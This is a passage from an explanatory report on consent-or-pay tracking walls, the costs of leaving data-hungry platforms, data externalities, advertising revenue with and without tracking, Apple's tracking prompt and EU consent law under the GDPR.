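Some websites that used to hide the option to refuse tracking now charge for it. In May 2018, the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* began asking readers to accept tracking or pay, and many other European publishers have followed. Meta brought this choice to Facebook and Instagram in November 2023, according to *Analysis of Meta 2026 changes to its consent for ads mechanism* (2026) by BEUC, a federation of consumer groups.

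*Paying for Privacy* (Müller-Tribbensee, Miller and Skiera, 2024) uses 17 months of records from a large German news publisher whose users could accept tracking or pay to avoid it. At the end of that time, 99.06 percent of the users who had made a choice accepted tracking and 0.94 percent paid. Those who paid viewed about 14 pages a day, compared with 6 for the others. The fee was about €4.25 a month before tax and also removed the advertisements. That is not much for one newspaper, but someone who reads ten websites with similar fees would have to pay more than €40 a month to avoid tracking on all of them.

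These percentages leave out people who saw the choice and left. To estimate how many left, Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues compared traffic at seven German publishers in the six weeks before and after each introduced its wall, and found no significant fall. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a large loss of readers, but not a loss of a few percent.

According to Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues, between 70 and 80 percent of people accept tracking on ordinary cookie notices that let them refuse for free. If the same readers faced both kinds of notice, at least 19 in 100 would refuse tracking when refusal was free but accept it when refusal cost money. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different websites and the layout of the free notices also affects how many people accept. But a gap this large is hard to explain unless many people who accept tracking when refusal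 costs money would rather avoid it.

noyb's *Pay or Okay Report* (2025), from an Austrian privacy group that campaigns against these walls, gives an even higher acceptance rate of 99.9 percent and asks whether such consent can be freely given. According to PPC Land's *European websites achieve North Korean consent rates through payment barriers*, noyb contrasts this with research in which only 0.16 to 7 percent of users genuinely want personalised advertising. The lower number is identical to the share who accepted every category on the German shopping website when the boxes were empty. If that is where it comes from, it counts clicks on an unusually discouraging notice, and noyb is making the same mistake as a company that treats its 99.9 percent as a sign of approval.

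In *I will never pay for this*, Morel, Karegar and Santos (2025) asked people directly how they decide. They held four online discussions with 14 people in Europe and showed them mock-ups with different prices and features. Most were reluctant or unwilling to pay, even though one mock-up cut the monthly fee from €2.67 to €0.45. Exclusive articles or a trusted publisher made some consider paying. Ten gave reasons for thinking the walls unfair and eight for thinking them fair, and some gave both. One called the offer "the illusion that we have a choice or something", while others said journalists have to earn a living and readers are free to leave.

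A sample of fourteen people is too small to show how common these opinions are. Half of them earned less than €1,335 a month after tax, so for some, refusing to pay may have had more to do with money than with how much they valued privacy. Several wanted an option that the walls lacked, such as advertising matched to the article instead of the reader, or a button to reject all tracking.

noyb's *'Pay or Okay' study* (2025) has since tested a third choice, advertising without tracking, and found that people preferred it. CADE's *noyb study finds users prefer non-tracking options when genuinely available* reports a sample of 510 people in Austria. Since noyb commissioned the work and the third choice was free, its popularity is not surprising, and it doesn't show how much people would give up to avoid tracking. A publisher that doesn't offer that choice can't tell which of the 99 percent who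 accept tracking would have taken it.

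## Can people refuse by going without the product?

A newspaper reader who wants neither tracking nor a fee can close the page and read something else. Companies use this to defend take-it-or-leave-it terms, since people who can easily walk away are under little pressure to accept. But going without a product can leave people much worse off, and it doesn't always stop the company from learning about them.

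### What makes leaving costly

A product has network effects when it becomes more useful as more people use it. Someone who prefers the privacy policy of a small messaging app gains little by installing it if all their friends use a larger one. The friends may prefer that policy too, but each has a reason to wait for the others to switch.

People also build up things they can't easily take with them, such as years of photographs, a seller's customer ratings or an email address that dozens of other accounts depend on. What they would lose by leaving grows with time, so a long-standing user usually loses more by refusing a new policy than they would have by refusing the original one.

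Sometimes an employer, school or public office chooses the product. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, gave Gizmodo (2019) the example of workers who must fill in their timesheets on an app that runs only on iPhones and Android phones. Pupils are in much the same position when their school sets homework through one company's software. A professor who normally blocked Google told the same reporter that he had to turn his blocker off to pay his taxes, because the US tax agency's website used Google's visitor-tracking software.

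Leaving a product also does little good if every rival has the same terms. Brewster Kahle, who founded the Internet Archive, described a friend's search for a television that wasn't "smart" and had no microphone. The friend ended up buying a computer monitor. A market like that would fail Raz's test of adequate options.

The reporter Kashmir Hill tested whether she could live without Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Apple. She blocked each for a week and then all five together, using a tool that stopped her devices from contacting the companies' servers. She missed messages from her husband and from a friend she was meeting for dinner, because the messaging app Signal ran on Amazon's computers. She needed expert help to send a colleague one large audio file. She replaced Google's search engine with Ask.com, whose owner also made money from people's searches. Hill concluded that Apple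 was the only one of the five she could avoid.

Her test was much stricter than refusing a data policy. Many of her problems arose because Amazon hosts other companies' websites, which people can visit without having to let Amazon use their data for advertising. The messages she missed are more relevant, since anyone who leaves a popular service risks losing touch with people who stay.

### Quitting alone and quitting together

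In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much money a person would want for being the only one to leave a platform. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students knew that the researchers might later offer them a randomly chosen sum, but only if their answers showed they would accept it, so they had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

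The researchers then described a mass deactivation, which they would carry out if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. They asked each student what payment they would want to quit once the other participants had also been asked to quit. Finally, they asked whether students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants, including themselves, deactivate their accounts.

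| Average among current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting while others stay | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Quitting after the others have been asked to quit | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone taking part quits | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Users who would rather everyone quit | 60% | 46% |

Suppose that, compared with nobody on campus having an app, a student is $10 worse off if everyone has it and $60 worse off if everyone has it except her. When everyone else has it, she will use it too, and will ask for $50 to stop. But she would pay $10 for nobody on campus to have it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap and compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

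The gap matters for deciding whether people use a service voluntarily. The $55 compares using TikTok with being left out while everyone else uses it, and part of it is the value of avoiding a harm that TikTok's popularity created. The figure alone therefore doesn't support the conclusion, which Varian might draw, that TikTok makes its users much better off. The later policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (2026) reports that 83 percent of participants who didn't use TikTok, and 56 percent of those who didn't use Instagram, would also pay for a campus-wide break. These students were still worse off because of the product, even though they had already refused it.

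Being in such a trap doesn't by itself make someone's agreement invalid. On Wertheimer's account, pressure invalidates agreement only if it is wrongful, and much of the pressure here comes from other students, who are entitled to use whatever apps they like. The company is more responsible if it makes life harder for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple, whose phones use green bubbles, which carry a social stigma, in text conversations with people who don't have iPhones.

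The students may also have disliked the apps for reasons unrelated to data. The researchers did not ask about privacy policies, and a student who wants TikTok gone because it wastes her evenings may not care what it records. The study shows that using an app is poor evidence that a person is glad it exists, and that someone who refuses its terms while others keep using it can give up a lot, whatever the reason for refusing.

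The exact amounts are uncertain. Participants thought the mass deactivation of Instagram had only about a 45 percent chance of happening, though those who thought it more likely favored the deactivation more. When the researchers asked directly, 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app, far fewer than the 60 percent who preferred a four-week break for everyone. For Instagram, the direct question gave the higher of the two figures, 57 percent. A general dislike of technology can't explain the result, because hardly anyone wanted to get rid of map apps, which the researchers included for comparison.

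### What happens to people who leave

People may overestimate how much they would miss a service. In an experiment published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 congressional elections, while a randomly chosen control group kept theirs. Those who left gained about an hour a day and spent some of it with friends and family, but they knew less about the news. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement. Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using Facebook's app about 22 percent less than the control group.

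*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* reports two larger experiments from the six weeks before the 2020 election. People who deactivated their accounts for all six weeks had slightly better emotional states than those who did so for only the first week, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Reason (2025) notes that the Instagram result is not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of effects the researchers tested.

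These results support the companies' case, because people who leave seem to manage well. If the fear of missing out is partly mistaken, as Bursztyn and colleagues allow, leaving is easier than people expect. But Allcott's main comparison left out anyone who had asked for more than $102 to deactivate their account, and those users probably had the most to lose. Participants also knew they could return to the same account and friends after a month. Facebook keeps the data in a deactivated account, so they hadn't withdrawn any of it.

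### Real substitutes

Many services have substitutes, and people use them. In November 2025 a US court ruled for Meta in the FTC's monopoly case against it. The FTC had argued that apps for keeping up with friends and family were a separate market, but the court found that TikTok and YouTube were reasonable substitutes for Meta's apps, based on evidence that people switch between them. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

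Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, studied how switching between apps changes when everyone has to move. In January 2025, when the United States was about to ban TikTok, they asked 900 young TikTok users how much money they would need to give up one other app. They then took the share of users who valued the other app more if they lost TikTok and subtracted the share who valued it less.

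For Instagram, the difference was about 14 percentage points if only that person gave up TikTok, but 48 points if the ban removed TikTok for everyone. Snapchat, which people mostly use for messages, was a substitute only if everyone left TikTok. So people did have alternatives, but these were worth much more if everyone switched together.

A less rigorous test at the University of Chicago supports the same conclusion. More than 800 undergraduates limited their use of TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every ten minutes they cut, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps. Earlier studies of people quitting alone had found an increase of between about one and four minutes. The test had no control group, so something else may have caused part of the difference.

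YouTube or TikTok can replace Meta's Instagram as an evening's entertainment, but may not suit someone who objects to Instagram's data policy, because all three sell personalised advertising. People do sometimes switch products because of data terms. In January 2021, after WhatsApp told users to accept a new privacy policy, its rival Telegram reported 25 million new users in three days. WhatsApp postponed its deadline but kept the policy, which Indian regulators later challenged. Many of Telegram's new users probably kept WhatsApp as well, since installing a second messaging app is much easier than persuading everyone to leave the first.

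The companies have a stronger argument with email, because people can change provider and still write to everyone they know. Hill paid €48 a year for an account with ProtonMail, which did not scan her messages for advertising. She noticed that not everyone could afford to do the same. Google also still received any message she sent to a Gmail address.

### What other people reveal

Google can learn about someone who has never opened a Google account from the people who write to them. Facebook users' data was also collected through their friends in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) reports that about 270,000 people downloaded an app that also passed on information about their friends, and that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the profiles of about 87 million users, nearly all of whom had never used the app.

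Data about one person can also help a company guess things about others who merely resemble them. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models this data externality. Each person has a trait the company wants to know, such as how much they would pay for a holiday, and can share a signal, which is the trait plus random noise. The company measures its uncertainty by the average squared error of its best guess. Sharing a signal reduces the error in the company's guesses about the person who shares it and about anyone with a correlated trait.

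Suppose you and one other person have traits with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the noise in each signal also has a variance of 1. A signal's total variance is then 2. Before anyone shares, the company's uncertainty about you is 1. Their formula gives the amount that each signal removes:

- The other person's signal alone: 0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32
- Your signal alone: 1² ÷ 2 = 0.50
- Your signal, once the other person has shared: (1 − 0.32)² ÷ (2 − 0.32) ≈ 0.28

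If you refuse and the other person agrees, the company's uncertainty about you still falls by almost a third. Refusing then protects only the remaining 0.28, so you have less reason to refuse.

This lowers the price of your data. If you value each unit of privacy at *v*, you would want at least 0.50*v* to share your signal when nobody else has shared. Once the other person has shared, you would accept 0.28*v*, about 45 percent less, even though you care about privacy as much as before. With a correlation of 0.9, the company could buy both people's data for 0.44*v*, less than it would pay for one person's alone. So people who sell their data for a low price, or accept a policy for very little in return, don't necessarily place a low value on privacy.

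Both people can end up worse off. Suppose each values privacy at 2 per unit, twice what the information is worth to the company. With a correlation of 0.8, the company can still profitably pay each of them about 0.55. That covers the privacy each gives up by sharing, but not the 0.64 each loses because the other shared. A person who refuses alone still loses the 0.64.

But if each expected the other to refuse, neither would sell at 0.55, because selling alone would cost them 1.00. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the company gets whichever of these outcomes it prefers. People who could commit to refusing together might do better, which is one argument for collective bargaining over data.

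The size of the effect depends on how alike people are. If the correlation between every pair of people were only 0.1, then by the same method, even the data of millions of others would remove no more than about 10% of the uncertainty about you. Your own data would keep most of its price, and refusing would still protect you fairly well. A company can learn far more if it finds people who closely resemble you.

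Competition between companies doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, adding a second platform may divide people between the two. This can raise the price of data, but it also leaves users with fewer people to connect with on each platform. In some cases the result is worse overall than a monopoly. The model assumes that everyone values these services enough to join one, so it cannot show how a company would respond if many people left altogether.

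### Adam's tattoo and Ben's arrest

Viljoen, a legal scholar, thinks these effects on other people are the main reason companies collect data. She therefore objects to treating them as a side effect like pollution, which is of no use to the factory that produces it. A company that trains a system to make predictions wants one person's data largely for what they reveal about others.

In her hypothetical example, Adam, a former gang member, posts pictures of his tattoos on a website for tattoo enthusiasts. He labels them as gang tattoos to help identify other members. A company buys the website and uses the pictures to build a recognition tool for the police, who then detain Ben because he has the same tattoo. Adam shared the pictures freely and approves of how the company used them. No improvement in how the website obtained Adam's consent would have helped Ben.

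Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company vertical and the one between Adam and Ben horizontal. Privacy law deals mainly with vertical relations by giving people rights over data about themselves. She concludes that such rights can't represent everyone with an interest in Adam's pictures, and that public, collective institutions should weigh those interests instead.

Viljoen's example is convincing about the limits of consent, but it doesn't show that Ben needs a say in what Adam posts. A rule against detaining people because of a tattoo would protect Ben even if he had no say. Giving everyone who resembles Adam a veto over what he shares would also block useful work, such as research in which some patients' records help doctors treat others. She accepts that data about groups can be valuable, so she wants institutions that can permit some uses and forbid others.

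Better substitutes would also help Ben less than Adam. If Adam disliked the website's terms, he could post his pictures on a rival site with better terms. Ben has no account to close, and his protection depends on what the law lets companies and the police do with data from other people.

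## What does it cost companies when users can refuse?

People can also refuse a data policy and keep using the service, if the company lets them. Companies warn that free services would disappear if many people did this. The California bill AB 566 proposed a single opt-out setting in web browsers. *Economic and Fiscal Impacts of AB 566* (2025), an analysis by the business lobby CalChamber, calls it a "false premise" that people who opt out can keep the same range of ad-funded websites. FTC staff once made a similar prediction about opting people out by default, according to the trade news site MediaPost.

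Researchers have compared what advertisements earn with and without tracking, but different studies measure the effect on different companies. A publisher is a website or app that sells advertising space, and an advertiser is a business that buys it. Intermediaries run the sale and take a share. Platforms such as Google and Meta sell space on their own services and also act as intermediaries for others. A loss for one company may not be a loss for the rest. In 2016, *Guardian* staff bought advertisements in their own newspaper and found that as little as 30 percent of the money reached it, according to the digital rights group EFF.

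### How tracking changes the price of an advertisement

When someone opens a web page, the publisher can ask an ad exchange to auction the advertising space while the page loads. If the exchange recognises the visitor's cookie, it can tell bidders that this person often reads about cars. *Online Tracking and Publishers’ Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019) studies auctions in which the highest bidder wins but usually pays only the second-highest bid. The publisher receives that price minus the exchange's share.

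Suppose a car dealer would pay $5 to show an advertisement a thousand times to people looking for a car, and a motor insurer would pay $4. If the advertising exchange can identify these people, the dealer wins the auction and pays the second-highest bid, $4. If it can't, the dealer and the insurer might bid only $1.50 and $1.20, because some visitors will never buy a car, and the price falls to $1.20.

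Tracking can also lower the price. If the dealer's only rival is a shoe shop that bids $1 for an unknown visitor, the dealer pays $1. Once the shop learns that the visitor wants a car, it might bid only $0.50, and the dealer would then pay half as much. So theory can't settle whether tracking helps publishers.

### Why the estimates differ

Marotta and colleagues compared advertisements shown to visitors with and without a cookie. In *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020) studied people who had opted out of behavioural advertising through AdChoices, the American advertising industry's own scheme. In *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers*, Laub, Miller and Skiera (2022) compared users advertisers could track with users they couldn't. Google disabled cookies in a randomised experiment, and Britain's competition authority later reanalysed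 the British part of Google's data. Johnson compares most of these results in *Economics of Digital Ad Identity*.

| Study | Data | Revenue per advertisement without tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Marotta and colleagues | 60 websites of one media company, one week in May 2016 | About 4% lower |
| Laub and colleagues | 111 publishers in the EU in 2016; later, 10,526 apps in the EU and US | 18% and 23% lower in the EU |
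| Johnson, Shriver and Du | One ad exchange with over 10,000 advertisers and publishers | 52% lower |
| Google | 500 top publishers | 52% lower; 62% for news |
| British competition authority | Google's British users | At most 70% lower |

The 4 percent depends heavily on statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, the media company earned $1.18 per thousand advertisements with a cookie and $0.74 without, a difference of 37 percent. Tracking doesn't explain all of that gap, because people with and without cookies also differ in their browsers, devices and locations. But Marotta and colleagues also adjusted for features of the advertiser that won the auction. A cookie is valuable partly because it attracts advertisers who pay more, so this adjustment may remove some of the effect they wanted to measure. Kircher, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Interventions and Publishers' Revenues*,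 leave the advertising agency out of their calculations for a similar reason.

The headline figure, a 4 percent gain in revenue from cookies, depends on the model used. Marotta and colleagues estimate average revenue per thousand advertisements at $0.93 without a cookie and $1.02 with one, a gain of about 9 percent. The 4 percent comes from a version of the model that uses logarithms, which gives less weight to unusually expensive advertisements. Their other well-known figure, a gain of $0.00008 per advertisement, matches the 9 percent.

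The websites also differ. The media company owned established newspapers and magazines, and advertisers may pay to appear in them regardless of who is reading. An exchange also sells space on thousands of websites that few people have heard of. Johnson, Shriver and Du found that publishers and intermediaries lost roughly the same proportion of their revenue, which is evidence against the idea that intermediaries keep nearly all of the gain from tracking.

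Google ran the only randomised experiment of the five, though it has an interest in showing that cookies are valuable. The British authority got a higher figure from the same data, partly by excluding people whose browsers already blocked cookies, since disabling cookies for them changes nothing. An ordinary publisher's loss from one untracked visitor is probably well above 4 percent.

None of this shows what would happen if everyone refused. Only 0.23 percent of the American advertisements that Johnson, Shriver and Du studied went to people who had opted out, so advertisers could easily spend their money on people they could track instead. If nobody were trackable, advertisers would spend some of that money on untracked readers again. Johnson doubts that they would spend all of it, because businesses that need to measure the sales from each advertisement might spend less.

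### What Meta's advertisers would lose

Meta collects data on what people do on Facebook and Instagram, and it also receives "off-site" data from other companies, such as what someone bought in an online shop. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers to test how much the off-site data is worth to advertisers. One of the researchers worked for Meta.

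Researchers estimated that the median cost of winning one additional customer was $38.16 with off-site data and would rise to $49.93 without it. That is 31 percent more per customer, or 24 percent fewer customers for the same budget. Small advertisers would lose the most, probably because they have fewer other ways of finding the few people who want an unusual product.

The experiment measures what one kind of data is worth to advertisers, so the 31 percent is neither Meta's own loss nor the cost of ending all personalised advertising. Meta would still have its own data and could get better at working without the rest. Apple's change to the iPhone in 2021 let researchers see how companies adapted.

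### Apple's tracking prompt

Until April 2021, iPhones gave apps an advertising identifier by default, which let companies recognise the same phone across apps. If someone saw a Nike advertisement on Facebook and then bought shoes in Nike's app, Nike could send the identifier to Meta, and Meta could tell that the advertisement had worked.

Apple's App Tracking Transparency requires an app that wants the advertising identifier to ask for permission to "track your activity across other companies’ apps and websites". People who tap "Ask App Not to Track" can still use the app, and they can also block all such requests at once. *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) reports that roughly 80 to 85 percent of people who saw the prompt refused. PPC Land's *Adjust's 2026 mobile app report* says that, among people who had not blocked the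 requests altogether, an average of 38 percent agreed by early 2026, up from 35 percent a year earlier.

Skiera, in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, reports that the trackable share of Apple advertising traffic in the United States fell from 73 to 18 percent. Trackable advertisements cost 51 percent more than untrackable ones. If an untrackable advertisement earns 1, the average before and after was:

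- Before: 0.73 × 1.51 + 0.27 × 1 ≈ 1.37
- After: 0.18 × 1.51 + 0.82 × 1 ≈ 1.09

Revenue from Apple users therefore falls by about a fifth if prices stay the same. Individual publishers may have lost much more. ZAW (2026), which represents the German advertising industry, reports that revenue at some app publishers fell by up to 80 percent. This is a worst case reported by an interested party, so it is weak evidence about the typical app.

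Facebook predicted in early 2022 that the change would cost it $10 billion that year, according to a news report cited in *Digital Platforms Implement Privacy Centric Policies* (Kesler, 2022). In the final version of their paper, Aridor and colleagues estimate that online sellers that relied heavily on Meta's advertising had 8 to 40 percent less revenue than sellers that relied on it less, depending on the estimation method. The losses fell mainly on smaller firms, which won fewer new customers.

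This is the best evidence that letting people refuse can hurt businesses other than the large platforms. But it doesn't show that people bought less overall, because some of the missing customers may have bought from the sellers in the comparison group.

### How companies adapted

Sellers moved some of their advertising from Meta to Google. Meta began estimating, rather than directly observing, how many sales its advertisements produced among people who refused tracking. Advertising companies could also recognise people in other ways, such as by login email addresses or by fingerprinting, which identifies a device by its combination of technical settings.

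Most free apps survived Apple's change to tracking. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) compared Apple's App Store with Google Play over the 18 months around the change. Developers released fewer new iPhone apps at first, but the number of apps soon recovered and users' ratings barely changed. Developers used slightly less advertising software and slightly more payment software. Cheyre and colleagues did not observe developers' profits, so some developers may have continued with lower incomes.

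Few apps started charging for downloads. Kesler later estimated the increase at 0.071 percentage points compared with Google Play, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four-month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026). In *Is data privacy a losing game?*, Duch-Brown, Genakos and Lyu studied the 5,000 top games and found that iPhone games even earned more after the change. Their developers released more major updates and redesigned the in-game purchase menus, though a news app has fewer things to sell this way.

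Kircher and colleagues studied an earlier change, when Apple blocked third-party cookies in all iPhone browsers in September 2020. The price of advertisements shown to iPhone users fell below the price for Android users, then matched it around June 2021. This may not have been a full recovery, because iPhone advertisements had usually sold for more before the block. Meanwhile, prices for advertisements shown to desktop users rose for several months, probably because advertisers could still track those users.

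Kircher and colleagues think new tracking methods explain much of the recovery. If so, publishers kept their income partly because users' refusals didn't work, and we can't tell from the recovery what effective refusal would cost. The outcome was worse under a stricter limit, when YouTube stopped targeted advertising to children and creators made considerably fewer videos for them. Advertisers couldn't switch to children who were still trackable, and the creators had few other ways to earn money.

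### What competition authorities objected to

Apple also sells advertising, but its personalised advertisements use data from its own services, so they don't need the tracking prompt. When Apple asks for permission, it uses a different prompt. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, took the preliminary view that the tracking prompt steered people towards refusing and Apple's own prompt steered them towards agreeing. It cited the order of the options, a warning hand symbol and the word "tracking", where Apple's own prompt used "personalised advertising".

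Apple's wording may have influenced the 80 to 85 percent figure by making people more likely to refuse, much as a bright "Accept" button makes them more likely to agree.

Publishers also often had to ask users for consent twice, because Apple's prompt did not satisfy European privacy law. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) fined Apple about €98.6 million. It found the double request disproportionate because Apple could have let publishers obtain consent in one step with the same level of protection. France had already fined Apple €150 million in March 2025.

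Germany closed its case in August 2026 without fining Apple or finding that it had broken the law. Apple agreed to remove the hand symbol and the word "tracking", and to let publishers combine the two requests and use up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data. Apple has four months from receiving the decision to make the changes, which will apply in almost all EU countries, according to Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*. Poland's authority accepted similar commitments in October, Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026) reports.

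ZAW thinks the German decision gives companies substantial grounds for claiming damages, though claims may be harder without a formal finding of infringement. On the privacy side, Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, expects longer and more complicated prompts. The authorities did not object to letting people refuse. Andreas Mundt, head of the Bundeskartellamt, said it was "expressly not our aim" to maximize consent.

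### Advertising without tracking, and fees

A publisher can still sell advertising space on pages shown to people who refuse. Contextual advertising matches the advertisement to the page instead of the reader, so an article about marathon training might carry an advertisement for running shoes. This works less well for general news, since few products go with a report about an election or a flood. Specialised websites cover subjects that are easier to match with products, but they may have too few readers to interest large advertisers.

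Johnson notes that the *New York Times* and the Dutch public broadcaster NPO increased their advertising revenue after European privacy rules became stricter. He thinks advertisers moved towards large, trusted publishers. If he is right, these successes don't show that smaller websites could do the same.

Subscriptions replace the revenue more directly, but a monthly fee takes a larger share of a poor person's income. If a service drops its free version, people who can't afford the fee lose access, including those who would have accepted the advertising. If it charges only those who refuse tracking, poorer people keep the service but have less freedom to refuse. Johnson, Shriver and Du found higher opt-out rates in wealthier American cities even though opting out was free, so a fee could widen that gap.

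People also vary greatly in how much they mind advertisements. In an experiment by Lin et al. (2024), some people would not uninstall their ad blocker even for more than $100, and a similar number would not install one for that much. Most people would install or uninstall one for less than $20. The experiment was about seeing advertisements rather than being tracked, but it suggests that making everyone pay would leave many people worse off.

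### Should the law take these losses into account?

In its 2025 decision against Meta's consent-or-pay offer, the European Commission wrote that large platforms must comply with EU competition rules whether or not they keep their previous profits. Barczentewicz objects in *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?* that this position ignores the economic harm of enforcement. He is especially concerned about small businesses that find their customers through Meta, many of which he expects to fail without personalised advertising.

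The Commission replies that rules meant to make markets fair will inevitably affect how platforms earn money. The law also allows it to suspend an obligation if exceptional circumstances threaten the viability of a platform's EU business. This is a reasonable reply about Meta's profits, since a company can't justify a practice just by showing that it is profitable. It is a weaker reply to the concern about small businesses, which Aridor and colleagues' results partly support. Lawmakers have good reason to count those losses when they decide how strict a rule should be, but a seller's benefit from someone's data doesn't show that the person agreed to its use.

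### How large would a fair fee be?

A fee that only makes up for refusal should equal the revenue a company loses when a person refuses to be tracked. Suppose a website earns €1 a month from showing advertisements to a reader it can track. The fee would be about 4 cents using Marotta and colleagues' estimate of the loss, 18 to 23 cents using Laub and colleagues' estimates, 52 cents using Johnson, Shriver and Du's, and at most 70 cents using the British authority's. Charging the full €1 would make sense only if the website also removed the advertisements.

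Johnson, Shriver and Du estimate the loss at about $8.58 in advertising spending for each American who opted out, presumably over a year, or roughly 70 cents a month. That figure covers display advertising across many websites, while the German news publisher whose readers could pay to avoid tracking charged about €4.25 a month for its own site alone. Its fee also removed the advertisements, and prices have changed since the American study, but the gap is large enough to suggest that such fees cover much more than the cost of refusal.

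The experiment with off-site data allows a rough guess at what refusal costs Meta. If advertisers kept paying the same amount for each new customer, Meta would have to charge about 24 percent less for advertisements that reach people who refuse to let it use that data. A fee to cover this loss would be about a quarter of what Meta earns from showing them advertisements. The fee would have to be higher for people who also refused to let Meta use their activity on Facebook and Instagram.

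Collecting a fee of a few cents a month could cost more than the fee brings in. A company might then charge more to cover the cost of processing payments, or let people refuse for free because that is cheaper. A fee based on the average loss per user would also be unfair to poorer users. They would pay as much as everyone else to refuse, although the company would lose less because advertisers pay less to reach them.

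## What does European law require of consent?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have one of six legal bases for each use of personal data. Three of them matter for advertising. The company can get the person's consent, show that it needs the data to carry out a contract with them, or rely on its legitimate interests, unless the person's rights outweigh those interests. Meta has tried all three since 2018, and its disputes with regulators have produced much of the European law on forced consent.

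### What the GDPR adds to an ordinary contract

Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear action. A pre-ticked box doesn't count, because leaving it ticked isn't an action. The rest of the test is in Article 7 and in the recitals, which are introductory passages that help courts interpret a law but aren't binding by themselves.

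Consent is specific if the person agrees to a particular use of their data. Under Recital 43, consent is presumed not to be free if a company bundles several uses into one agreement when it could have asked about each separately. In January 2019, the French data protection authority fined Google €50 million, partly because people creating an account on an Android phone had to agree to personalised advertising, speech recognition and other uses all at once.

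Under Recital 42, consent is not free if the person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse or withdraw "without detriment". Article 7(3) lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires companies to make this as easy as giving it. This makes consent very different from a two-year phone contract, which a customer can't stop paying the day after signing. If a company offers a service in exchange for data, its customers can therefore withdraw their consent to the data use whenever they like.

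"Detriment" raises the baseline problem again, since a company can say that people who refuse only miss out on something they had no right to. Under Recital 43, consent is presumed not to be free if a company makes a service depend on it when the service could be provided without it. This partly supplies the entitlement that critics must show under Wertheimer's account of coercion.

### Why conditions are not always illegal

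Article 7(4) is the main rule on forced consent. It requires authorities assessing whether consent is free to take "utmost account" of whether a company has made a service conditional on consent to data use that the service does not need. This is weaker than a ban on such conditions, which the European Parliament proposed in 2014 but the final law does not contain.

A company that makes its service conditional on consent can try to show that people still agreed freely. Guidelines issued in 2020 by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, allow a company to ask for consent if the company itself also offers a genuinely equivalent service to people who refuse. The Board did not accept a rival's product as the alternative, because people's freedom would then depend on what other companies sold.

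Italy's highest court had been more permissive in 2018, in a case under the older privacy law. It held that a website could require people to consent to advertising in order to receive its newsletter, because they could do without the newsletter or get similar information elsewhere. By that reasoning, a chatbot company with several rivals could impose conditions that a dominant social network could not. The Board's approach would allow either company to impose them only if it offered an alternative of its own.

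Article 7(4) applies only to consent. If a company needs data to provide its service, it can rely on its contract with the user and doesn't have to ask for consent. This gives companies a reason to describe as much of their data use as possible as part of the service.

### Advertising as part of the contract

The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. On the same day noyb, the privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed four complaints about what it called "forced consent". The complaints concerned Google's Android, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Facebook users had to accept new terms or delete their accounts, and noyb argued that nobody could consent freely under those conditions.

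Facebook replied that it had not relied on consent for personalised advertising. It argued that its users had accepted a contract for a personalised service, and that the advertising was part of that service. If this were right, any company could avoid Article 7(4) by writing the data use it wanted into its terms, because a click that failed the test for consent would still count as accepting a contract.

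The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta because Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin, accepted the argument in a draft decision. Authorities in other countries objected, and in December 2022 the European Data Protection Board overruled the Irish regulator. The Board reasoned that people join Facebook mainly to keep in touch with others, and that Facebook can let them do that without studying their behaviour to choose advertisements. The Irish regulator then fined Meta €390 million over Facebook and Instagram, more than four years after the complaints.

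In April 2023 Meta switched its legal basis to legitimate interests instead of asking for consent, and let people object by filling in a form. This lasted only a few months, though Meta later used the same basis for AI training.

### The Court of Justice in July 2023

The next ruling came from a competition case. In 2019 Germany's Bundeskartellamt prohibited Facebook from combining its users' data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and other companies' websites without the users' consent. Meta challenged the order, and a German court referred questions about the GDPR to the EU's Court of Justice, which answered them on 4 July 2023 in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21).

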